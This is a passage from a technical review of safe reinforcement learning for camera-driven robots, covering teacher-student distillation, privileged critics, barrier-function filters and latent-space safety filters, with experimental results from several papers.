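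One set of experiments used much stricter rules, under which a violation ended the episode or wiped out most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian then failed in a different way, learning to do almost nothing on five of the six tasks and so earning almost no reward. It found a policy that was both useful and safe only in the cave.

### Why the results differ

CRAX (Tomilin and colleagues) calls safe learning from pixels an open challenge, while SafeDreamer (Huang and colleagues) reports nearly zero cost from cameras. Both can be right because their experiments differ in several ways.

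| | Camera input | Memory | Training steps | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAX | One image, from the robot or from outside | None | 500 million | 25 |
| Safe SLAC | Image from the robot | Latent state | 1 to 2 million | 25 |
| SafeDreamer | Front and rear views | Latent state | 2 million | 2 |
| HASARD | Image from the agent | Recurrent layer | 500 million | Set for each task |

The agents in CRAX trained for 250 times as many steps as SafeDreamer's and had a looser limit, so neither a shortage of training nor a stricter limit can explain the trouble there. The lack of a world model is not a sufficient explanation either, since PPO-PID kept its costs under control in HASARD without one.

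Memory is a more promising explanation. The more successful camera agents could all combine successive images, while those in CRAX had to act on a single frame. A single frame does not show how fast the robot is moving or where hazards are once they have left the picture. Memory of hidden hazards would matter less with the external camera, which had the worst results, but that camera's single frames do not show speed either.

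The tasks may account for the rest. CRAX has more densely packed hazards than Safety-Gymnasium, and its robots choose continuous movements, while the agents in HASARD choose from a short list of actions. HASARD also has no vector version against which to measure the reward its agents lost by relying on a camera. Giving the camera agents in CRAX a recurrent layer or several successive frames, with everything else unchanged, would test the memory explanation directly. If their costs then fell to the level of the vector agents, the single frame was the cause of the difference.

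## Passing safety behaviour from a privileged teacher to a camera-driven student

The camera agents described so far learned their constraint by trial and error. An engineer who already has a policy that drives safely on exact readings can instead use it as a teacher and train a camera-driven student to copy its actions. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) note in *To Distill or Decide?* that copying converges faster and more steadily than reinforcement learning without the true state, probably because it separates learning to see from learning to act. But the student gets only the teacher's actions, not its cost function or its limit d, so whether the student stays within the limit depends on where it makes copying errors.

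### How the student copies

In the simplest procedure, behaviour cloning, the teacher drives in the simulator while the program stores the camera image and the action the teacher chose using the true state at every step. The student then trains on these pairs. For continuous actions such as speed, it usually minimises the squared error given in the first section. For a choice among a few actions, it minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability it assigns to the teacher's action. Neither loss includes the simulator's cost.

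These data cover only the places the teacher visits. If the teacher always passes hazards with half a metre to spare, a student that drifts to within 10 cm of one receives images unlike any in its training set, and its next action is likely to be wrong as well. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a student with error probability ε per step on the teacher's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps, because an early mistake can cause mistakes at every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

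Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), therefore lets the student drive:

1. The teacher drives, and the student trains on the recorded pairs.
2. The student drives, and for every state it reaches the program records the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. The program adds the new pairs to all the old ones, retrains the student and goes back to step 2.

The second step is easy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and the teacher can label millions of states. The student's cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most about u·T·ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate on the student's own states, and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose a wrong turn puts the robot in a hazard zone that the teacher needs five steps to leave, so that u = 5. With an error rate of 1% over 1,000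 steps, the bound allows 50 extra unsafe steps, twice the usual limit of 25. This is a worst case, but it means that 99% agreement with a perfectly safe teacher does not guarantee that the student meets the limit.

### A hazard that only the teacher sees

More data cannot help if the student's images don't show what the teacher based its choice on. In the earlier example with two paths and a hidden hazard (a reward of 10 for passing, a cost of 1 for a hit, a limit of 0.1 on expected cost), a teacher that sees the hazard always takes the other path. Its data therefore pairs the same image with "left" half the time and "right" the other half. A student that minimises cross-entropy on this data gives each action a probability of one half and hits the hazard half the time, so its expected cost is 0.5, five times the limit.

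A policy that waits 80% of the time would stay within the limit and earn 2. The student cannot learn it from this teacher, because the teacher never waits. DAgger does not change this, since the teacher's label at the fork is always "left" or "right".

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. Given enough data and a large enough network, the student's policy is

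student(o) = average of teacher(s) over all states s that produce the observation o

with each state weighted by how often it occurs in the data. This averaging can break the limit even when the student could make a good guess. Suppose the hazard is on the left in 90% of episodes. The student then goes right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time, and hits the hazard in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of episodes. Always going right would hit it in only 10%, which is within the limit, and would still earn the full 10.

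The student also does not learn to turn and look before passing, the strategy that earned 9 in the earlier example. The teacher receives the hazard's location as input, so it never turns to look, and its data contain no examples of turning.

Song and colleagues measure the size of the gap with what they call the decodability error, which is one minus the probability of the most likely state, given everything the student has observed. It is 0.5 at the fork and zero if the images always reveal the state. They prove that if the student copies perfectly, the distribution of its episodes differs from the teacher's by at most twice the sum of this error over all steps. The bound applies to the probability of any event in an episode, including a collision, so an error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps can raise the chance of a collision by at most 20 percentage points.

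Song and colleagues tested students on simulated walking and running, giving them three successive frames and adding random noise to the motors. As the noise increased, distillation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. The noise creates uncertainty that a few frames may not resolve. Training the teacher with extra motor noise sometimes made it easier to copy, which fits their theory that smoother teachers, whose actions change little between similar states, are better. A student that confuses two such states makes a smaller mistake.

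### Telling poor coverage from missing information

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) compared several ways of copying a teacher that sees more than the student. In TunnelVision, an agent crosses a small grid with randomly placed obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it. In CollectHealth, the agent collects objects and its observations are much larger. The table gives the share of episodes in which each policy succeeded.

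| | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with full information | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| DAgger | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning alone | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| RAIL student | 1.00 | 0.98 |

DAgger closed most of the gap in CollectHealth, so poor coverage caused much of the trouble there. It barely helped in TunnelVision, where the student has to turn to see what is beside it and the teacher never needs to. Reinforcement learning scored perfectly in TunnelVision, so the student's narrow view is enough for the task. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's information, every imitation method matched the teacher or came close. These results are success rates with no cost limit, but the same comparison would be useful for safety, because if a student still breaks its limit when it has all the teacher's information,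 a hidden hazard is not the cause.

RAIL trains two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce nearly the same internal representation of the same moment. It restricts the teacher to learning a policy from this representation alone, and the student then uses that policy with its own encoder. The teacher's reinforcement learning must not alter the encoders. When it did, the teacher still scored 0.99 in TunnelVision but the student fell to 0.18, because the representation had come to include a lot of information that only the teacher had.

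*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) uses a softer restriction, reducing the teacher's reward when it takes actions the student cannot reproduce. In the TunnelVision comparison, this raised the student's success to 0.74 but lowered the teacher's to 0.95. On a running task, the teacher's reward fell by more than half.

Restricting the teacher to the student's information suits a cost limit well. At the fork, a teacher trained this way under the limit would pass 20% of the time, and the student could copy that policy exactly. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to safe learning, using a teacher that does not know where the hazards are, explores more when more of the cost budget remains, and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. The student has to receive the costs too, so a robot outside the simulator would need a way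 to detect its own violations.

Other methods keep the privileged teacher and change the student's training. Weihs and colleagues use a weighted loss:

loss = w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w is close to 1 where the student can reproduce the teacher's actions and close to 0 where it cannot. At the fork, the student would therefore learn mostly from its own experience. But the published method learns only from reward, so a safe version would have to include cost in the second term. *PILOT* (2026), a method for drones, adds a penalty for outputs that break physical limits or come too close to obstacles. Such a penalty can correct a bad average. For example, if the teacher passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average path hits the pillar, and the penalty discourages the student from choosing that path.

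The information gap between teacher and student does not directly harm safety when the teacher's extra information is only about the task. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small policy that adjusts the movements of a vision-language-action model to avoid obstacles. The teacher and student both receive the positions and sizes of nearby obstacles as numbers, but only the teacher receives the target object's position. The student learns from both reward and the teacher. When putting objects into a container with obstacles present, it had an average collision rate of 15%, compared with 37% for a policy trained without a teacher. The paper does not report a separate score for the full method's teacher, so the share of its safety that passed to the student is unknown. The student also never had to find obstacles in an image.

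### Privileged critics instead of a privileged teacher

A critic that sees the true state during training, like PIGDreamer's, gives the policy no actions to copy. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared this arrangement with DAgger using a teacher that sees the full state. The DAgger student improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score than the policy trained with the critic.

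The two paths show why a critic avoids the averaging problem. A privileged critic assigns going left a cost of 1 when the hazard is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The policy receives the same image in both cases, so over many episodes its updates reflect an average cost of 0.5. With the multiplier λ from the first section, passing is worth 10 − 0.5λ and waiting is worth 0. The policy therefore learns to pass more often when λ is below 20 and to wait more often when λ is above 20. Adjusting λ pushes the policy towards the cautious mixture that the copying student could not learn.

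The critic's input should also include what the agent has observed. Two robots in the same place, with the hazard in the same place, may face different risks if only one has turned to look. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that a critic that receives only the state is generally biased, and that for policies with memory its target may not be well defined. A critic that receives both the state and the agent's history has no such bias. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show for simple critics that the extra information removes the errors that arise when different states look alike to the agent. The critic may not need the whole state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), critics given a well-chosen part of it matched or outperformed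 critics given all of it.

### What PIGDreamer gained

PIGDreamer, which Huang and colleagues developed from SafeDreamer, gives its critics two latent states, one built from the agent's images and one built from privileged information. It also uses privileged information to predict reward and cost during training. To align representations, it computes a latent state from the image and the privileged information together, and trains the latent state computed from images alone to match it. Only the image-based world model and the policy run after training.

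Alignment also averages, but it averages beliefs about the world rather than actions, because the latent state consists of probabilities. If the images do not show which path contains the hazard, the image-based state can assign a probability of one half to each side, and the policy can then learn from experience to wait in that state. A student that copies actions instead averages the teacher's actions directly into "half left, half right".

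Huang and colleagues compared PIGDreamer with plain distillation of a privileged safe teacher, using 64×64-pixel images and a cost limit of 2. The table gives reward first, then cost.

| | Plain distillation | PIGDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 2 | 6.59 / 4.54 | 11.61 / 1.31 |
| Car Goal | 11.74 / 3.08 | 17.37 / 0.93 |
| Racecar Goal | 10.21 / 3.47 | 10.99 / 1.17 |
| Point Push | 12.26 / 12.37 | 17.10 / 1.15 |
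| Point Button | 6.77 / 11.12 | 5.97 / 2.01 |

Plain distillation exceeded the limit on all five tasks, while PIGDreamer exceeded it only on Point Button, by 0.01. The paper describes PIGDreamer's cost as near zero. However, another of its tables, which compares PIGDreamer with older algorithms, lists costs of 4.2 on Car Goal, 6.8 on Racecar Goal and 12.5 on Point Button, and the paper does not explain the difference. The advantage over distillation is therefore better supported than the claim of near-zero cost.

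On a second benchmark, with two tasks for a four-legged robot and one for a humanoid, plain distillation did worse than SafeDreamer, which learned from images alone, without privileged information. Distillation averaged a reward of 1.08 and a cost of 11.87, compared with 4.52 and 4.24 for SafeDreamer. PIGDreamer, which trains with privileged information, averaged 10.68 and 4.59, more than double SafeDreamer's reward but with no reduction in cost.

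Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of distillation to the information gap, which is plausible because a single forward camera misses many of the hazards in the privileged data. But unlike Mammadov and colleagues, they did not train a student with the teacher's full information, so they cannot rule out that poor coverage also contributed.

In the ablation, PIGDreamer without the alignment did only slightly better than a version with no privileged information. The privileged critics and predictors therefore contributed little by themselves, and most of the gain came from training the image-based state to encode more information. On Point Button, where some objects move, even an agent that received the privileged information while acting did no better, so the teacher's extra knowledge was not worth passing on in that task.

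### Does an agent without privileged information underestimate risk?

The first section questioned the theorem behind PIGDreamer's claim about underestimated risk, and the two paths show what goes wrong. In its one-step form, the theorem's inequality is

Σₛ b(s) · maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state s given what the agent has observed, and Q(s, a) is the value of action a in that state. On the left, the agent chooses the best action for each state separately. On the right, it has to choose one action for all the states it cannot tell apart.

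The inequality is correct and has long been known. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the same full-state formula as an upper bound on what a partly sighted agent can attain, because less information cannot produce a better solution. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) uses the same bound. The full-state value for reward may therefore exceed what the agent can earn, as it does at the fork.

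Huang and colleagues then treat cost in the same way, still taking the maximum, so their inequality describes an agent that is trying to hit the hazard rather than avoid it. The inequality holds for this agent, which hits the hazard every time with sight, for a cost of 1, and half the time without sight, for a cost of 0.5.

The inequality reverses for an agent that minimises cost to pass as safely as possible. The lowest cost of passing is 0 with sight and 0.5 without. A full-state estimate of the safest possible behaviour therefore underestimates the risk for the camera-driven agent, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

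The mistake does not undermine PIGDreamer's experiments, because its critic networks estimate the cost of the policy being trained, not of the best or worst possible policy.

### A safety filter that needs only a camera

The control barrier function (CBF) filter by Yoo and colleagues is the most direct attempt to pass an explicit safety rule to a camera-driven student. A wheeled robot crosses a site where a person is walking. A navigation policy proposes an acceleration and a turning rate, and the student filter corrects them using three recent colour frames and the robot's speed.

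The teacher runs in a simulator that knows exactly where the person is and how fast they are moving. Yoo and colleagues restricted it to what the student could in principle infer. The teacher uses the nearest surfaces within the camera's field of view, and takes account of the person only if they were in that field in at least one of the three frames. If the person has since left the view, the teacher estimates their velocity from the last sighting and extrapolates. For example, it would place someone last seen 0.4 seconds ago, walking at 1.2 m/s, about half a metre further on. (As described, the rule checks the field of view but not whether something blocks it, so a person behind a pillar may still count as seen.)

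Because the person may have stopped or turned, the teacher replaces the barrier value h with a more cautious one:

h − β·σ

where σ is the uncertainty in h caused by the velocity estimate and β sets the degree of caution. The teacher assumes more uncertainty about a pedestrian's speed than about their direction.

Yoo and colleagues collected training data by recording the navigation policies driving with and without the teacher's filter. The unfiltered runs include approaches to collisions that runs with a purely safe teacher would never contain. The student did not drive during data collection, so the data cover its likely mistakes less directly than DAgger would. They also had the teacher correct many proposed actions for the same images, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Because the filter seldom has to intervene, the student could score well by approving almost every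 action, so they also trained it to predict from the images whether the person was in view.

The CBF's guarantee does not carry over to the student. In the earlier wall example, the teacher limits the robot to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m. Student outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 m/s have the same squared error, but only 0.6 m/s exceeds the limit.

The simulated tests covered three sites and three navigation policies, with 100 trials for each combination. The table gives percentages of trials.

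| | No collision | Hit the person | Hit a static obstacle | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 53.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| Teacher | 91.5 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
| Student | 86.1 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| Teacher without the velocity margin | 87.4 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Student of that teacher | 82.8 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 9.2 |

The student kept about 86% of the teacher's improvement over no filter, but it collided over 60% more often than the teacher, in 13.9% of trials compared with 8.5%. The teacher used only information that should be available in the frames, so most of this difference probably comes from the difficulty of extracting that information. Collisions with static obstacles more than doubled even though the teacher reacted only to surfaces in the camera's field of view, which supports this explanation.

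Removing the velocity margin increased collisions with the person by nearly five percentage points for both teacher and student. So the student learned the teacher's caution from images, without receiving the person's velocity or its uncertainty. The margin also caused more trials to run out of time. Yoo and colleagues did not test a teacher with unrestricted information, so their results do not measure how much the restriction helped.

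They then ran the filter on a real robot, with five people who did not appear in the training data. The robot avoided every collision in 39 of 90 runs without the filter and in 71 of 90 with it. Collisions with people fell from 29 to 10. The filter had learned only from rendered images, and much of its safety behaviour survived the change to real ones, although 21% of filtered runs still had a collision.

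Yoo and colleagues trained a separate student for each site on a photorealistic reconstruction of that site. The real runs therefore tested the students with new people and real camera images, but in familiar surroundings. Yoo and colleagues leave a single filter that works in unseen places to future work.

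## Whether the learned representation contains the constraint

Yoo and colleagues could train their camera-driven filter because a simulator computed the right correction for each image. For some hazards, nobody can write a rule for computing that correction. For example, a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but no formula gives the distance to a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore builds a safety filter on the latent state of a world model trained on recorded images and actions. If a dangerous and a harmless situation produce the same latent state, such a filter must respond to both in the same way.

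### How a latent safety filter works

The filter has four learned parts:

1. An encoder compresses the current camera image, together with the previous prediction, into a latent state z.
2. A world model predicts the next latent state z′ for a proposed action.
3. A classifier gives each latent state a number ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has happened and positive otherwise.
4. A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure from that state.

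The classifier alone would react too late, because a failure often becomes inevitable before it happens. In one simulated task, an arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In an example run, the classifier marked a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The value function comes from the safety Bellman equation:

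V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. In words, the value of a state is the lower of two numbers: how safe the state is now, and the value of the best next state that any action can reach. The cumulative cost of the first section adds up over an episode, whereas this value depends only on the worst moment. It therefore suits rules that must hold at every step.

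Suppose ℓ is 1 for an upright block, 0.5 for a tipping one and −1 for a fallen one. If no action can catch a tipping block, its value is min(0.5, −1) = −1, even though the classifier rates it as safe. The robot can either tip an upright block or leave it alone, which keeps it in the same state, so the upright block's value V satisfies V = min(1, max(−1, V)). Every number from −1 to 1 solves this equation, and a learning algorithm could settle on any of them.

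A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, removes this ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues take this form from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

For the upright block this gives V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is V = 1. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation uses their average value. The value function is trained entirely on sequences that the world model generates, so training it does not require the robot to cause further failures.

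During operation, the filter passes the proposed action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.

A safety filter that uses a learned world model works almost as well as one given the true state if the observations show everything that matters. Nakamura and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated car that must steer around one obstacle, using an image and the car's heading. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the image-based fallback policy avoided it 240 times, and one trained on the true state avoided it 246 times. The researchers caution that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

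### Wax: a hazard the camera does not show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the camera can't detect the quantity that a safety constraint limits. A real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. One world model received only RGB images, and another received both RGB and infrared images, which show temperature. Both trained on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control.

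In the tests, the robot's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter with infrared input lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the RGB-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

Kim and colleagues call it an estimation gap when the observations do not determine whether the robot is currently violating the constraint. Visible melting, for example, often accompanies overheating but does not reliably indicate temperature.

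The RGB filter intervened at about 69 °C on average, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. (This and the later temperatures assume that image brightness rises evenly over the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, which fits the 72 °C threshold.) One test suggests that the world model was the cause, since the RGB model still predicted overheating when given a recorded sequence in which the arm lifts the pan to safety. If the model predicts failure for both lifting and waiting, taking the maximum over actions does not favor lifting.

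The same pattern appears in predictions 16 steps ahead. Both models caught about 80% of the unsafe outcomes, but the RGB model also marked about 17% of the safe outcomes as unsafe, compared with less than 1% for the model with infrared.

In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc, but the RGB image shows burn marks only after it leaves. The RGB-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, where burn marks never became visible, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared input, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off the disc before it overheated.

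Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model for the wax task. It received only RGB images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well, so the infrared images served as privileged information. The new filter lifted the pan in 20 of 20 trials.

The filter with extra training still could not time its interventions accurately. It took over at about 67 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, while the filter with infrared input took over at about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to estimate temperature from a colour image. That was enough here because lifting the pan too early did no harm, but a task that required the wax to melt would call for a temperature measurement.

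### Measuring what an image reveals

To detect an estimation gap in advance, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y. They divide it by the total uncertainty H(Y):

normalised information = ( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y)

The result is 0 if the observation does not help to predict the label and 1 if it determines the label. In practice, a linear classifier is trained on the encoder's output, and the remaining uncertainty about the label is calculated from the classifier's predicted probabilities on held-out data. This gives an estimated lower bound on the result.

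| | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, RGB | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, RGB | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

The RGB camera's 87% accuracy on the wax task is misleadingly high because unsafe outcomes are rare. In the 16-step test, about 10% of wax outcomes were unsafe, so a classifier that always answers "safe" would be right about 90% of the time. Its normalised information would be 0, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, would be 0.5. Balanced accuracy also shows much of the RGB camera's weakness.

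The F1 score, which Kim and colleagues use for predictions, has the same flaw when "safe" is the positive class. Always answering "safe" would score about 0.947 on the wax predictions, higher than both the RGB model (0.899) and the model trained to reconstruct infrared (0.943). The 20 successful lifts are therefore much better evidence for the infrared model than its F1 score.

A low score on the information test does not prove that the information is absent, since a linear classifier may be unable to use it. The test also uses single images. The model trained to reconstruct infrared scored only 0.15, yet its filter lifted the pan every time. Its latent state carries memory, so it might infer the heat from how long the pan has been on the plate, though the experiments did not test this. The results for wax come from little data, since the final evaluation used a tenth of 40 recordings.

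### Rice: a spill the camera shows too late

In the second hardware study, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. The RGB camera scored 0.962 because it shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but it cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues use the term "prediction gap" for cases like this, where observations identify a failure when it occurs but cannot reliably predict it. A touch sensor on the gripper's finger provided the missing information.

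Here the world model simulated the next 16 steps of a proposed pour, and the filter compared the highest predicted probability of a spill with a threshold. The filter used no value function. In 50 trials with a filled bottle and no intervention, the RGB model assigned a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

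An overall score on recorded data would not have revealed the problem. In the 16-step test, the RGB model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991. On the few samples where the two models disagreed, the RGB model scored 0 and the model with touch scored 0.738.

Kim and colleagues did not try to improve the RGB model's forecasts. They changed the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that sets a cut-off from held-out examples so that the error rate stays near a chosen level:

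1. They took the 50 recorded spills and noted the highest spill probability that the model had predicted for the action sequence responsible.
2. They sorted these 50 numbers.
3. They chose the threshold so that the filter should accept at most about 12% of such sequences. For 50 spills, this is the sixth-lowest number.

The threshold was 0.02 for the RGB model and 0.24 for the model with touch, so the RGB filter rejects any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. The 12% bound holds on average over calibration sets and new trials, provided the new spills come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

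| Share of trials in which the robot poured | RGB | RGB and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bottle (a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Calibration made the two filters equally safe with a filled bottle, but the RGB filter blocked most harmless pours. It allowed nearly the same share of pours from filled and empty bottles, so it hardly distinguished them. Like the robot that could not see which of two paths contained the hazard, it limited risk mainly by preventing action.

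### What an encoder can discard

The colour images did not show the temperature of the wax or the contents of the bottle. An encoder can also lose information about a plainly visible hazard, because the usual training objective does not require it to keep that information.

Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent state. A second term in the objective keeps the latent states spread out, because otherwise the model could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this objective can reach its minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small error grows unless the controller corrects it. The proof uses a linear system whose stable part is predictable on its own and has the right spread,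 so the encoder can leave out the unstable part without making the training objective any worse.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) considers a cart that balances a pole, with an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position. The pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so a model can predict these latent states perfectly. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. No alarm placed after the encoder can help, because it receives only the latent states and the actions, which are the same in both runs.

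They also trained 30 encoders with and 30 without an extra loss term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. They scored safety from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge, and estimated how much it varied among states that the encoder could not distinguish. The median variation was 0.80 without the extra term and 0.03 with it. Prediction error did not reveal the improvement and was slightly higher on average for the better encoders. These encoders received the exact physical state, so the result still needs to be tested with images.

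As a different remedy, Toso and colleagues propose that the model also reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states at the beginning and end of a sequence. For linear systems, they prove that exact reconstruction preserves every direction that the actions can influence within the sequence. This guarantee does not cover the position of a fixed obstacle, because the robot's actions do not change it.

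### How much needless refusal a representation forces

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (November 2026) tested this situation in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner pushes a ball through a simulated maze containing one randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either immediately or while braking afterwards.

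They compared three designs, which differ in where the safety labels enter the training:

- **Planner latent:** a classifier uses the latent state of an unchanged world model, which they had trained with the action-reconstruction remedy.
- **Jointly trained latent:** the world model also learns to predict the safety labels.
- **Safety latent:** a separate, smaller encoder learns from the safety labels alone, while the planner keeps the original world model.

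The overlap measures how cautious a filter must be with each representation. Similar latent states and actions were grouped into cells, and the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. If 450 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 450 in order to refuse every hazard. It can allow the other 550, so the overlap is the lowest rate at which such a filter can refuse safe actions while refusing every hazard.

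Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on each latent state, because a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell. They calibrated it to accept about 2% of hazards.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
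| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The last row comes from 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block's position differed, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. On the planner latent, the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The images showed the block, but the encoder had discarded almost all information about it. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little.

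The scene pairs are stronger evidence than the overlap that information is missing. The planner latent has 192 numbers and the safety latent has 20, so the planner latent's cells may separate states by details unrelated to safety. The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With twice as many, it fell to about 85% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent.

Refusal rates also depend on the classifier. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the exact state, including the block's position, compared with 16.1% when given the safety latent, even though the exact state contains all the information. A representation can apparently make a constraint easier to learn as well as preserve it.

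The rows on accepted hazards show that a filter can meet its average guarantee while accepting a much higher share of one type of hazard. All three filters met the 2% target overall, but the filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. It still met the target because it accepted fewer of the other hazards.

With the planner running, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals under the safety latent, the same share as with no filter. It reached 39% under the planner latent and 32% under the jointly trained latent. Without a filter, 48% of all episodes ended in a contact, compared with 7% for the safety latent, 4% for the planner latent and 1% for the jointly trained latent. The filter with the most goals reached therefore also had the most contacts. The 2% target does not apply to these runs, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, not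 on actions the planner chose. They tested only one maze and one world model, so the ranking of the designs may not hold elsewhere.

### What an engineer can check before deployment

Testing the sensor requires an instrument that measures the hazard directly. In the wax task, labels from the infrared camera showed that the RGB camera was inadequate. An engineer can use such labels to compare the normalised information from the ordinary sensor with that from the better one. If the ordinary sensor scores badly, the engineer can use a classifier that takes several images as input to test whether memory would help, before buying new hardware.

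An engineer can test the encoder with pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, checking whether the latent state and the filter's decision change. This is easy in a simulator and often possible with real objects. If the image changes but the latent state does not, the engineer needs to retrain the encoder or add a separate one. If the image does not change either, the robot needs a different view, a memory or another sensor.

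Engineers need to test a model's predictions in situations where the choice of action affects safety. They can simulate a safe and an unsafe action from the same moment and check whether the model predicts different outcomes. The RGB model for the wax failed this test when the action was lifting the pan. Low average prediction error is a poor substitute for this test, as the cart example showed. Agreement among several models isn't enough either, because *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) found that they can share the same mistake.

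A good failure classifier does not guarantee a good filter either. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several pretrained vision models on Safety-Gymnasium's task of driving a car to a goal. Without a filter, there were 61.1 violations per episode. With DINO, the classifier's output had a correlation of 0.927 with the simulator's measure of danger, but the filter still allowed 35.8 violations per episode. With VC-1, the correlation was only 0.789, yet the filter allowed 19.4. In both cases, the vision model was trained further along with the classifier or filter, which usually reduced violations.

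The car also reached its goal in only 24% of episodes with the VC-1 filter, compared with 100% without a filter. Tests of the complete robot should therefore count unnecessarily blocked actions as well as constraint violations.

Calibration on held-out data can then set the thresholds. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates both the failure classifier and the world model's prediction error, and plans with a margin for each. The blind spot for the block suggests checking the error rate separately for every known type of hazard. The calibration data should also come from the policy the robot will use.

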